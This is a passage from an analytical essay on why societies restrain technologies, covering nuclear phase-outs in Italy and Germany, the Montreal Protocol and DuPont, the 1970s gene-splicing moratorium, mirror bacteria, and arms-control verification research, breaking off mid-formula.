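The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was much worse. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded during a safety test and burned for days, and the wind carried fallout across Europe. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. In a 2005 report, United Nations agencies and the affected governments estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Estimates that include the rest of Europe are several times higher, but they depend on disputed assumptions about the harm from low doses.

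On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and three of them melted down. Japan's government has attributed one death to the radiation. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and local authorities have linked over 2,000 deaths, many among old people, to the strain and disruption of the evacuation.

### Italy, Germany, France and the United States

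Italy held referendums on nuclear power after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. In November 1987, about four-fifths of voters rejected measures that helped the government build more reactors, and Italy soon closed the four it had at the time of Chernobyl. Silvio Berlusconi's government later tried to revive nuclear power, but 94 per cent voted against it in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. Italy went on importing electricity, much of it from reactors in neighbouring countries.

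Germany's anti-nuclear movement helped create the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998. A 2002 law set out a gradual phase-out of nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within days of the Fukushima accident, shortly before important state elections. It immediately closed eight of the 17 reactors and set closing dates for the rest. The last three stopped in April 2023, a few months late because of the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The timing of the reversal is unusually good evidence that public fear changed policy, though much of the change restored Germany's earlier plan.

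France had large protests too, and a demonstrator died at one in 1977. But the country had little coal or gas, and after the oil shock of 1973 a few officials and a state-owned electricity company planned dozens of reactors without a referendum. The reactors eventually supplied about 70 per cent of the country's electricity. A 2015 law set a target of reducing that share to half, but parliament dropped it in 2023. French people also feared nuclear power, but they had fewer chances to vote on it or to delay construction in court.

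The United States never banned nuclear power, but its utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. New safety rules forced builders to redesign plants already under construction, and the rules multiplied after the accident at Three Mile Island. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' comparison of three restrained technologies, attributes a tenfold rise in building costs to safety oversight. Regulation alone seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, since interest rates were high and utilities managed many projects badly. Orders had also collapsed before the accident because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

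Fear had a clearer effect at Shoreham on Long Island, where a utility spent about $6 billion on a reactor. After Three Mile Island, regulators required an evacuation plan for the surrounding area. The county decided that no plan could work on a crowded island and refused to take part. In 1989 the utility agreed to close the plant, which had never sold power commercially.

### What Germany's phase-out cost

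*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) gives the best-known estimate of the cost. The three economists trained a statistical model on hourly records from power plants, then compared what the plants did with what they would probably have done if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) puts these deaths at 1,100 a year. At that rate, the phase-out would have caused about 4,400 deaths in four years, more than the 4,000 that the United Nations report expected Chernobyl to cause among the people most exposed.

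In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They argue that the phase-out would seem worthwhile only to someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

The first version implies a value of at least $7.6 million for each death, so a lower value would reduce the total substantially. Researchers calculate the deaths from small changes in pollution across a large population, so nobody can identify the people who died. The comparison also assumes that the reactors would otherwise have stayed open, although the 2002 law would have closed many of them within about a decade. Supporters of the phase-out argue that it helped build support for wind and solar power, which later displaced coal, and that Germany could have closed its coal plants first. These objections could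 lower the estimate a lot, but the air pollution was still harmful. German voters could easily imagine another Fukushima, but deaths from coal smoke attracted little attention.

### The case against reactors

Opponents of nuclear power reply that an average year is the wrong test, because a very unlikely accident could still empty a region for decades, and insurers do not cover the full damage. War has added a danger that most designers did not plan for. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia power station in Ukraine in March 2022, and fighting has repeatedly cut its outside power supply. Civilian programmes also train people and build equipment that a later government could use for weapons, as India and Iran have shown.

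Used fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years. Finland has built a deep underground store for it, but most countries have not. Italy still keeps the waste from its old reactors in temporary sites, according to the Associated Press article *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

Cost is now probably the strongest objection to nuclear power. Flamanville 3, France's newest reactor, started up 12 years late, and its construction cost rose from €3.3 billion to about €13 billion, or roughly €8 million per megawatt. Many governments now prefer small modular reactors, which companies hope to build largely in factories. But the Associated Press reports industry estimates of €3 billion to €6 billion for a 300-megawatt reactor, or €10 million to €20 million per megawatt. Michele Governatori, an adviser at the Italian think tank ECCO, told the agency that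 private investors have little interest in reactors that are uncompetitive or not ready. Germany's decision also looks less bad when nuclear power is compared with cheap wind and solar power instead of coal, though wind and solar need storage or other plants for the hours when they produce little.

### National bans and their reversal

Each country that gave up nuclear power did so on its own. Italy and Germany did not ask France to close its reactors in return, and China went on to build more than any other country. Chernobyl's fallout had crossed many borders, which gave governments a reason to act together. In 1986 they signed treaties to warn and help one another after an accident, but none that limited reactors. A country could reduce its own risk by closing its plants, whatever its neighbours did, without losing any military advantage.

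Countries came closest to coordinating their reactor closures when they imitated one another. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) quotes a Spanish clean-energy representative who told a reporter in 2024 that Spain was right to close its reactors because Germany, Europe's leading economy, had done so: "We are following them." The article describes how Germany's example lost its appeal once Russian gas stopped flowing to German factories.

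Since 2025 several governments and electorates have changed course.

| Place | Decision | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025 | Investors must pay for new or refurbished reactors |
| Switzerland | Parliament voted on 18 June 2026 to lift the ban on new reactors | Voters have the last word |
| Italy | The Senate approved a legal framework on 23 September 2026 | The government has a year to write detailed rules |
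| Taiwan | Voters rejected the "nuclear-free homeland" policy on 28 November 2026 | The last plant to close could restart in about two years |
| Spain | Parties that favour nuclear power won the election on 29 November 2026 | A new government must cancel the planned closures |

Some of these decisions were firmer than others. ee-news.ch's *Parlament* (2026) reports that the Swiss lower house voted only 100 to 98 against sending the bill back for more work on financing. The Italian Senate voted 81 to 51, but its law does not authorise any reactors. In Spain, housing and inflation mattered too, and Heatmap News says that energy was far from decisive in the election. Taiwan's vote was a more direct judgment on the policy. nuclear-news' *Taiwan votes to end ‘nuclear-free homeland’ policy and reopen door to nuclear* (2026) notes that the island had shut its last working reactor only in 2025.

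In October 2026 the Green Party of England and Wales ended its longstanding blanket opposition to nuclear power and will now judge projects one by one. Andrew Stirling, an academic who has advised the British government on energy, called the change "completely irrational" and said that history had broadly vindicated the party's old concerns (nuclear-news, *Green party drops longstanding opposition to nuclear power*, 2026, reprinted from the Guardian).

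Supporters of the reversals give similar reasons in most of these places. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made imported gas look dangerous, governments want to cut carbon emissions, and they expect data centres and electric heating to need much more power. The bans weakened as these pressures grew and fear of reactors faded. In a June 2026 survey reported by the Associated Press, about 55 per cent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant, and support was strongest among younger people, who cannot remember Chernobyl. No treaty bound these countries to their bans, so each could change its policy without consulting the others.

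The effects of a ban can outlast the fear that caused it. Italy has had no working reactor since 1990, and any new one is still years away. Germany has not reversed its phase-out, and its utilities have been dismantling the old reactors. A future German government that wanted nuclear power would probably have to build new plants, at a cost closer to Flamanville's than to that of the old ones.

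## Two profitable technologies: ozone-destroying chemicals and gene splicing

Italy and Germany could close their reactors on their own, but no country could protect the ozone layer by itself, because the chemicals that damage it spread through the whole atmosphere. Those chemicals were already a large business when governments agreed to limit them in 1987, but governments have since almost eliminated them. In 1974 biologists had tried similar restraint with gene splicing, which soon became a large business too, but their moratorium lasted only about seven months.

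### Spray cans and skin cancer

General Motors' laboratories developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, in the 1920s. CFCs are cheap and not poisonous, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam, clean electronic parts and push liquid out of spray cans. By the mid-1970s, the chemical company DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

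CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what probably happened to them. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, then loses it to a loose oxygen atom:

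Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine can then react with more ozone, and a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer, eye disease and crop damage.

Americans could easily act on this fear, because deodorant works just as well from a stick or a pump. DuPont warned that CFCs supported 200,000 jobs and asked for two or three more years of research, but its customers did not wait for the results. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and the federal government banned most of them in 1978.

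European governments rejected the American approach, and their companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. As a result, by Maxwell and Briscoe's account, American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market and faced idle factories and low prices for more than a decade. Fear of ozone loss then faded in the early 1980s, when the US National Academy of Sciences reduced its forecast of the loss from as much as 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. The Reagan administration also had little interest in new rules.

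### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone levels over their Antarctic station had dropped by more than a third since the 1970s. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss. According to NOAA (2026), the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, the loss happens there because a ring of strong winter winds traps very cold air over Antarctica, and clouds form in the stratosphere. Chlorine and bromine react with the cloud particles and become much more destructive to ozone once the sun returns in spring.

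In 1986 scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs or natural causes had produced the ozone "hole", but the hole alarmed people in a way that a decline in average ozone had not. David Doniger, a lawyer for an American environmental group, warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, about two weeks before scientists announced aircraft measurements that strongly linked chlorine to the hole. Governments therefore agreed to large cuts before they had good proof of what was causing it.

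The proof soon led them to go further. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6 per cent in winter.

| Meeting | What richer countries agreed to do about CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Halve production by the end of the 1990s |
| London, June 1990 | End it by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | End it by the end of 1995 |

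### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont fought regulation for more than a decade before it supported an international limit in September 1986. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, weeks after its chairman, Richard Heckert, had told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Doniger told the Los Angeles Times that a late conversion was better than none.

Heckert said that DuPont had acted as soon as the evidence was solid, which is partly true. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists ran the standard models with the latest production figures and found that continued growth in production would cause serious ozone loss under almost every assumption. The 1988 announcement came within a week of the panel's report.

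Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. Ordinary CFCs earned little by the 1980s. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were on sale, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and the spray-can ban had shown it the disadvantage of rules that applied only to American firms. An international limit would bind its European rivals too. In 1987 the company still told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a critical history by campaigners.

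DuPont's chemists had identified several possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped paying for the research when the threat of regulation receded. It spent heavily on bringing them to market only after it decided to support a limit. The common claim that the ozone treaty was easy because substitutes already existed is therefore only half right. Regulation also produced alternatives that DuPont had not planned for. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or found ways to avoid cleaning them, which ruined the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

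Falkner (2005) argues more generally that companies help make environmental rules through their choices about technology. DuPont fits that description, but its interests alone would not have produced a treaty, because it had known about the substitutes for years and preferred to keep selling CFCs. The substitutes became worth developing when public fear made regulation likely.

### A million deaths against $21 billion

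The Reagan administration was divided over the treaty. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, favoured hats and sunglasses as an alternative, and he was widely ridiculed. That same month *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987), a memorandum from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, gave the treaty's supporters evidence of its benefits. It estimated that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20 per cent would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. A further cut of 30 per cent would prevent another 78,700. The first step accounted for about 93 per cent of the deaths prevented, mainly because it avoided decades of growth in production.

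Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that cost-benefit calculations explain American support for the Montreal Protocol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of about $21 billion. Even if every other country had refused to join, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion by making the same cuts alone. In the arms race game, this corresponds to a danger so great that a state does better to hold back whatever its rivals do. Other countries' participation in the treaty more than doubled the American gain.

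These estimates run far into the future and put a price on deaths that might never occur. The council's figures also assumed that people would not change their behaviour, for example by staying out of the sun. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still have been many times the costs.

Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes Sunstein's use of the ozone story as a lesson in cost-benefit analysis. The dates partly support this objection. EPA's final *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) appeared in August 1988, 11 months after the treaty was signed, and the United States had been pressing for cuts well before Moore wrote. The calculations probably helped the treaty's supporters win the argument inside the White House, but they cannot have started the American push for cuts.

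### How the treaty made joining cheaper than staying out

A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could in theory have kept making cheap CFCs and selling them to everyone else. The treaty therefore banned members from buying CFCs from non-members, later from selling CFCs to them, and then from importing their refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. As more countries joined, the market left to non-members shrank.

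Poorer countries had a fair complaint, because richer ones consumed more than 80 per cent of all CFCs. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to meet each deadline, but China and India still refused to join. In London in 1990, the richer countries agreed to pay for the switch away from CFCs through a Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The richer countries protected companies such as DuPont by rejecting compulsory licensing of the new chemicals.

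Members can also bring forward the deadlines for chemicals already listed without ratifying a new treaty each time. This let them start with a modest cut and deepen it as the science improved and substitutes became available. Every country in the United Nations has ratified the protocol.

Poorer countries still need the fund because they are now replacing two generations of substitutes. Some of the first generation damage ozone slightly, and the second generation warms the climate. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years.

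### Catching illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. Production for such uses should have ended everywhere by 2010. But in May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, so somebody was probably making it again.

The difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which placed the source in the north, and other industrial gases in the same air pointed to eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and many openly admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 another team examined data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which had recorded sharp peaks when the wind blew from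 China. The team traced the winds backwards in computer models and attributed 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level.

The harm was small because scientists noticed early. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* finds that the extra CFC-11 had very little effect on ozone up to that point. But foam releases its gas slowly, so new buildings might still have held much more of it. If they did, and if production took another ten years to die out, the ozone layer would recover about two years late.

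No inspector had to enter China to detect this breach. But the method works only where there are monitoring stations downwind, and large parts of the world have none. In Kigali, governments discussed adding stations in poorer regions and doing more to stop illegal trade, but agreed on neither.

### The ozone layer in 2026

The ozone hole varies with the weather, so one year's size is weak evidence of a trend. According to the United Nations weather agency, WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, with a maximum shortfall of 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records because an unusually strong ring of winds kept more of the air cold. Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, said in NOAA's announcement that it could have been one to two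 million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* puts the ozone layer's return to 1980 levels at about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates are from a 2022 assessment and may prove optimistic. The treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators thought only 0.5 per cent would leak and that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical leak at 3.6 per cent and the possible delay to recovery outside the polar regions at about seven years. Governments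 have been slower to close this gap than they were to ban spray cans, perhaps because few people have heard of it.

### Biologists stop their own experiments

Gene splicing means using enzymes to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people, and Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a simpler method that many laboratories could copy, so one scientist's decision to wait could no longer prevent risky experiments.

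In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. No law backed the request, but nobody is known to have defied it. This was coordinated restraint among rivals, since a laboratory that waited while others went ahead would have lost credit for discoveries. The restraint came from elite fear, because most of the public had never heard of the technique.

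About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They disagreed sharply about the danger, and some thought there was none. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they could be sued if a laboratory worker fell ill. The next morning, nearly all of them voted to replace the moratorium with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. Riskier work required sealed cabinets, filtered air and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They postponed a few experiments, such as those with the most dangerous germs. The organisers left weapons off the agenda, which kept the discussion manageable but excluded the secret weapons work that Soviet scientists were doing as the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

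In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines that set four levels of laboratory safety, from P1 to P4, and banned several types of experiment. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants, but private companies did not have to follow them.

### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The public became afraid after the scientists had settled on their rules. In the summer of 1976, Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in an old building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been quarrelling with Harvard for years, held crowded public hearings and warned that the scientists might produce an incurable disease or "even a monster".

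The city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents who knew very little about DNA at the start. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and closer study made them less afraid. In January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead under slightly stricter rules than those of the NIH, and the council agreed in February. Biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge, partly because it had clear rules when other cities did not.

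### Small risk or large profits

In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate gene splicing and passed none. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

By then, scientists had learned more about the danger. The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut after so long in test tubes, and specialists who met in 1977 doubted that anyone could turn it into an epidemic germ by accident. The NIH also paid for a direct test of the original fear. In a maximum-security laboratory, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which catch the virus very easily. The mice almost never became infected, so splicing had made the virus far less dangerous. Decades of work in thousands of laboratories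 have since produced no known epidemic from a spliced organism.

Gene splicing was becoming a business at the same time. Boyer helped found Genentech, the first large gene-splicing company, in April 1976. It produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and its shares more than doubled within an hour of going on sale in October 1980. Companies wanted the NIH to lift its ten-litre limit on bacterial cultures, which was too low for producing insulin commercially, and the NIH began granting exceptions. The historian Susan Wright has argued that scientists' and companies' interests shaped the whole reassessment. In her account, the experts concentrated on whether one weakened strain could start an epidemic and paid much less attention to other organisms or to the workers who would handle them.

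Money cannot explain the end of the moratorium, because the scientists voted at Asilomar more than a year before Genentech existed, though they did want to get on with their research and avoid legislation. Money's role in the later loosening of the rules is harder to judge. The test results would have justified most of it even without the companies, but commercial pressure probably made it faster and broader, and nobody with comparable money was paying for research into the remaining risks. If the mice had fallen ill in 1979, the companies would have lobbied hard against tighter rules.

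### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to work towards creating mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Natural life uses only one form of its main building blocks, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

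A mirror bacterium could be dangerous because living things recognise each other by shape. An immune system finds and breaks down germs with molecules that fit theirs, and many of these would not fit a mirror germ. The viruses and other microbes that keep natural bacteria in check might not attack it either. It would have trouble feeding on natural sugars and proteins, but some nutrients have no left or right form. The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium could live on these, spread through soil and water, and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave it up.

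Glickstein (2026), in RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says that mirror life might be possible in 10 to 30 years. Since the warning, scientists have met to discuss it in Paris, in Manchester and at Asilomar, 50 years after Berg's conference there. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror organisms. No treaty forbids making them, and governments have only begun to decide what to do. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the American biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea.

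Such wide agreement is easier to reach while there is nothing to sell. No company makes money from mirror bacteria, and an escape could kill the people who made them, as Nixon feared of germ weapons. Mirror molecules, however, could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and researchers want cheaper ways to produce them. One way would be to build a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It would be very useful to drug companies, and it would be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists want to ban the research and others want to restrict it heavily. They will probably find it much harder to agree on where it should stop once a mirror ribosome is earning money.

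## Why some technologies are easier to limit than others

Work on mirror molecules may become harder to restrict once it makes money, but profit is only one obstacle to limiting a technology. Rivals must also be able to detect each other's cheating, and the inspections this requires may reveal secrets useful in a war. Researchers who compare many weapons have found that these problems vary greatly between technologies.

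### When inspections reveal too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Thorough inspection would expose a violation at once, so the inspecting side could respond just as it would have without a deal.

Real inspectors see much more than that, so a deal needs both a minimum and a maximum level of openness. Inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspectors' government would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose it takes a 60 per cent chance of detection to deter cheating, but the inspected state feels safe only with inspections that give at most a 40 per cent chance. No deal is then possible, even though both sides would gain from one. A deal is harder to reach when a state can build the weapon quickly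 or in civilian factories, which raises the minimum, or keeps other secrets at the same sites, which lowers the maximum.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it was hiding something. The office that had concealed the old programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, and he lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and was supporting plots to overthrow him. In recordings captured after the American invasion of 2003, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

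Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Iraq's acceptance is plausible, but it is doubtful that this would have prevented the war. The United States invaded even though inspectors had returned in November 2002, entered some of the palaces and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted those programmes.

Inspections can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, British officials feared that if inspectors saw how low the country's stocks of war material had run, France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The head of the navy ministry called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Khrushchev later gave a similar reason for keeping inspectors out.

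Governments can sometimes get round the problem by limiting where inspectors go. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors watched reactors and enrichment plants closely but had no routine access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Governments can also use inspectors from a neutral organisation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 33 treaties and found that those between two countries relied on the countries' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while those among many countries used an organisation's inspectors about 47 per cent of the time. But neutral inspectors help only if the inspected state believes they are neutral, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

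### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments limited warships but not drones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, divide the problem into two parts. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian form. It depends on what the two forms look like, how states develop and deploy them, and how fast a state could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

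Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspectors checking a drone factory for armed drones may also learn trade secrets and the weak points of many other drones. Nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that nuclear inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but did not mention any risk to their other forces.

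Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology when its distinguishability is low, and a close look is more dangerous when its integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect agreement to be least likely when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination they call the "dead zone". To test this, they listed 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and rated each high or low on both measures. Because some ratings changed over time, they had 29 episodes to compare. The table shows the number of episodes in which they found at least one agreement.

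| | Military form easy to distinguish | Military form hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | 2 of 2, including long-range rockets since 1970 | 3 of 6, including nuclear technology |
| Many uses | 16 of 16, including warships and aircraft | 1 of 5, the exception being biological weapons |

States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where outsiders could easily distinguish the military form of a technology, but in only four of the 11 where they could not. This count of agreements is generous because it includes narrow limits and three cases in which the victors of a war imposed terms on the losers.

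The evidence for integration is weaker. Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons were both rated hard to distinguish, with few military uses but many civilian ones. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons with nuclear technology, where they expect strong inspections. That matches what happened, but the ratings don't justify separating the two. If chemical weapons also went in the dead zone, states would have reached agreements in two of its six episodes, compared with two of five for technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses, which is hardly a difference with so few cases.

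The negotiating records provide better evidence that both problems matter. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 but never reached an agreement. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could approach satellites, and the Americans refused because they considered it civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft could reveal sensitive information and create "an unacceptable risk". Hostility alone cannot explain these failures, because the same two governments signed the INF Treaty in 1987. But Reagan also wanted to preserve the option of missile defences in space, which a ban could have restricted.

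Rockets, by contrast, became easier to limit. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing the number of long-range missiles each had. The Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while the rockets for spacecraft had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans then stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the rockets themselves, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that relied on visible differences between missiles and space rockets. Both explanations are probably partly right, since those differences would have been little use to a government that could not see them.

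The study's 24 technologies exclude semiconductors, engines and powerful computers because they are not weapons in themselves. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate all three as hard to distinguish and widely used, and note that no arms control agreement limits them. Including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is, because rivals had little reason to want limits on them.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. Governments took this approach to poison gas in the Geneva Protocol. Other countries can usually see an attack more easily than a hidden factory, but they can respond only after the harm is done.

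### Oversight in 128 agreements

In April 2026 about 60 specialists and students spent two days at Uppsala University in Sweden studying its database of arms control agreements. One team, Wan and colleagues, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the kind of oversight they provided. Under the strictest kind, someone outside the government checks whether it is complying. Under weaker kinds, governments report on themselves or only discuss complaints. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight.

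Leaving inspectors out of an agreement is sometimes a fragile political choice, as Wan and colleagues call it, but sometimes inspectors are unnecessary. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no provisions for verification, and American officials thought they could detect such weapons themselves. The naval treaties between the world wars also had no verification provisions.

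Wan and colleagues count 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which, New START, has now expired. They use "independent" loosely, including treaties under which American and Russian inspectors checked each other, but the drop is too large for that to explain. They believe that strict inspections need some trust between rivals that still feel vulnerable to each other, and that this combination disappeared with the optimism of the 1990s. Public fear doesn't fit the timing well, because it had already faded by the 1990s, when governments accepted the most inspection.

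Some kinds of agreement do not require good relations. War on the Rocks points out that countries have achieved arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. The 1963 test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, though it needed no inspectors.

More dangerous weapons tend to come with stricter checks. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether visits happen automatically. Agreements on the more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. START I scored highest, at 58.7, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so small differences mean little.

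One explanation for the highest scores is that each superpower wanted to inspect the other and could insist on it. That fits the three American-Russian treaties at the top of the list but not the Iran deal, which came fourth with 48.8 although inspectors checked only Iran. Sanctions and the offer to lift them gave Iran a different reason to accept inspections.

In *Signed but Not Sealed*, a third Uppsala team (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found no significant relationship between how demanding a treaty's inspections are and whether governments that signed it go on to ratify it. They suggest that domestic politics matters more. Although this appears to conflict with Coe and Vaynman's argument, the data omit the treaties that would best test it, because a government that cannot tolerate inspections will usually refuse to sign.

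### The price of giving up civilian uses

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out the civilian value of a banned technology. They note that, between the world wars, the great powers could have made limits on tanks easy to check by banning all motor vehicles. That would have removed the need to tell army lorries from civilian ones, but it would also have left everyone without lorries.

A simple illustration adds this cost. Suppose a state keeps an agreement when

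pL ≥ (1 − p)G + V

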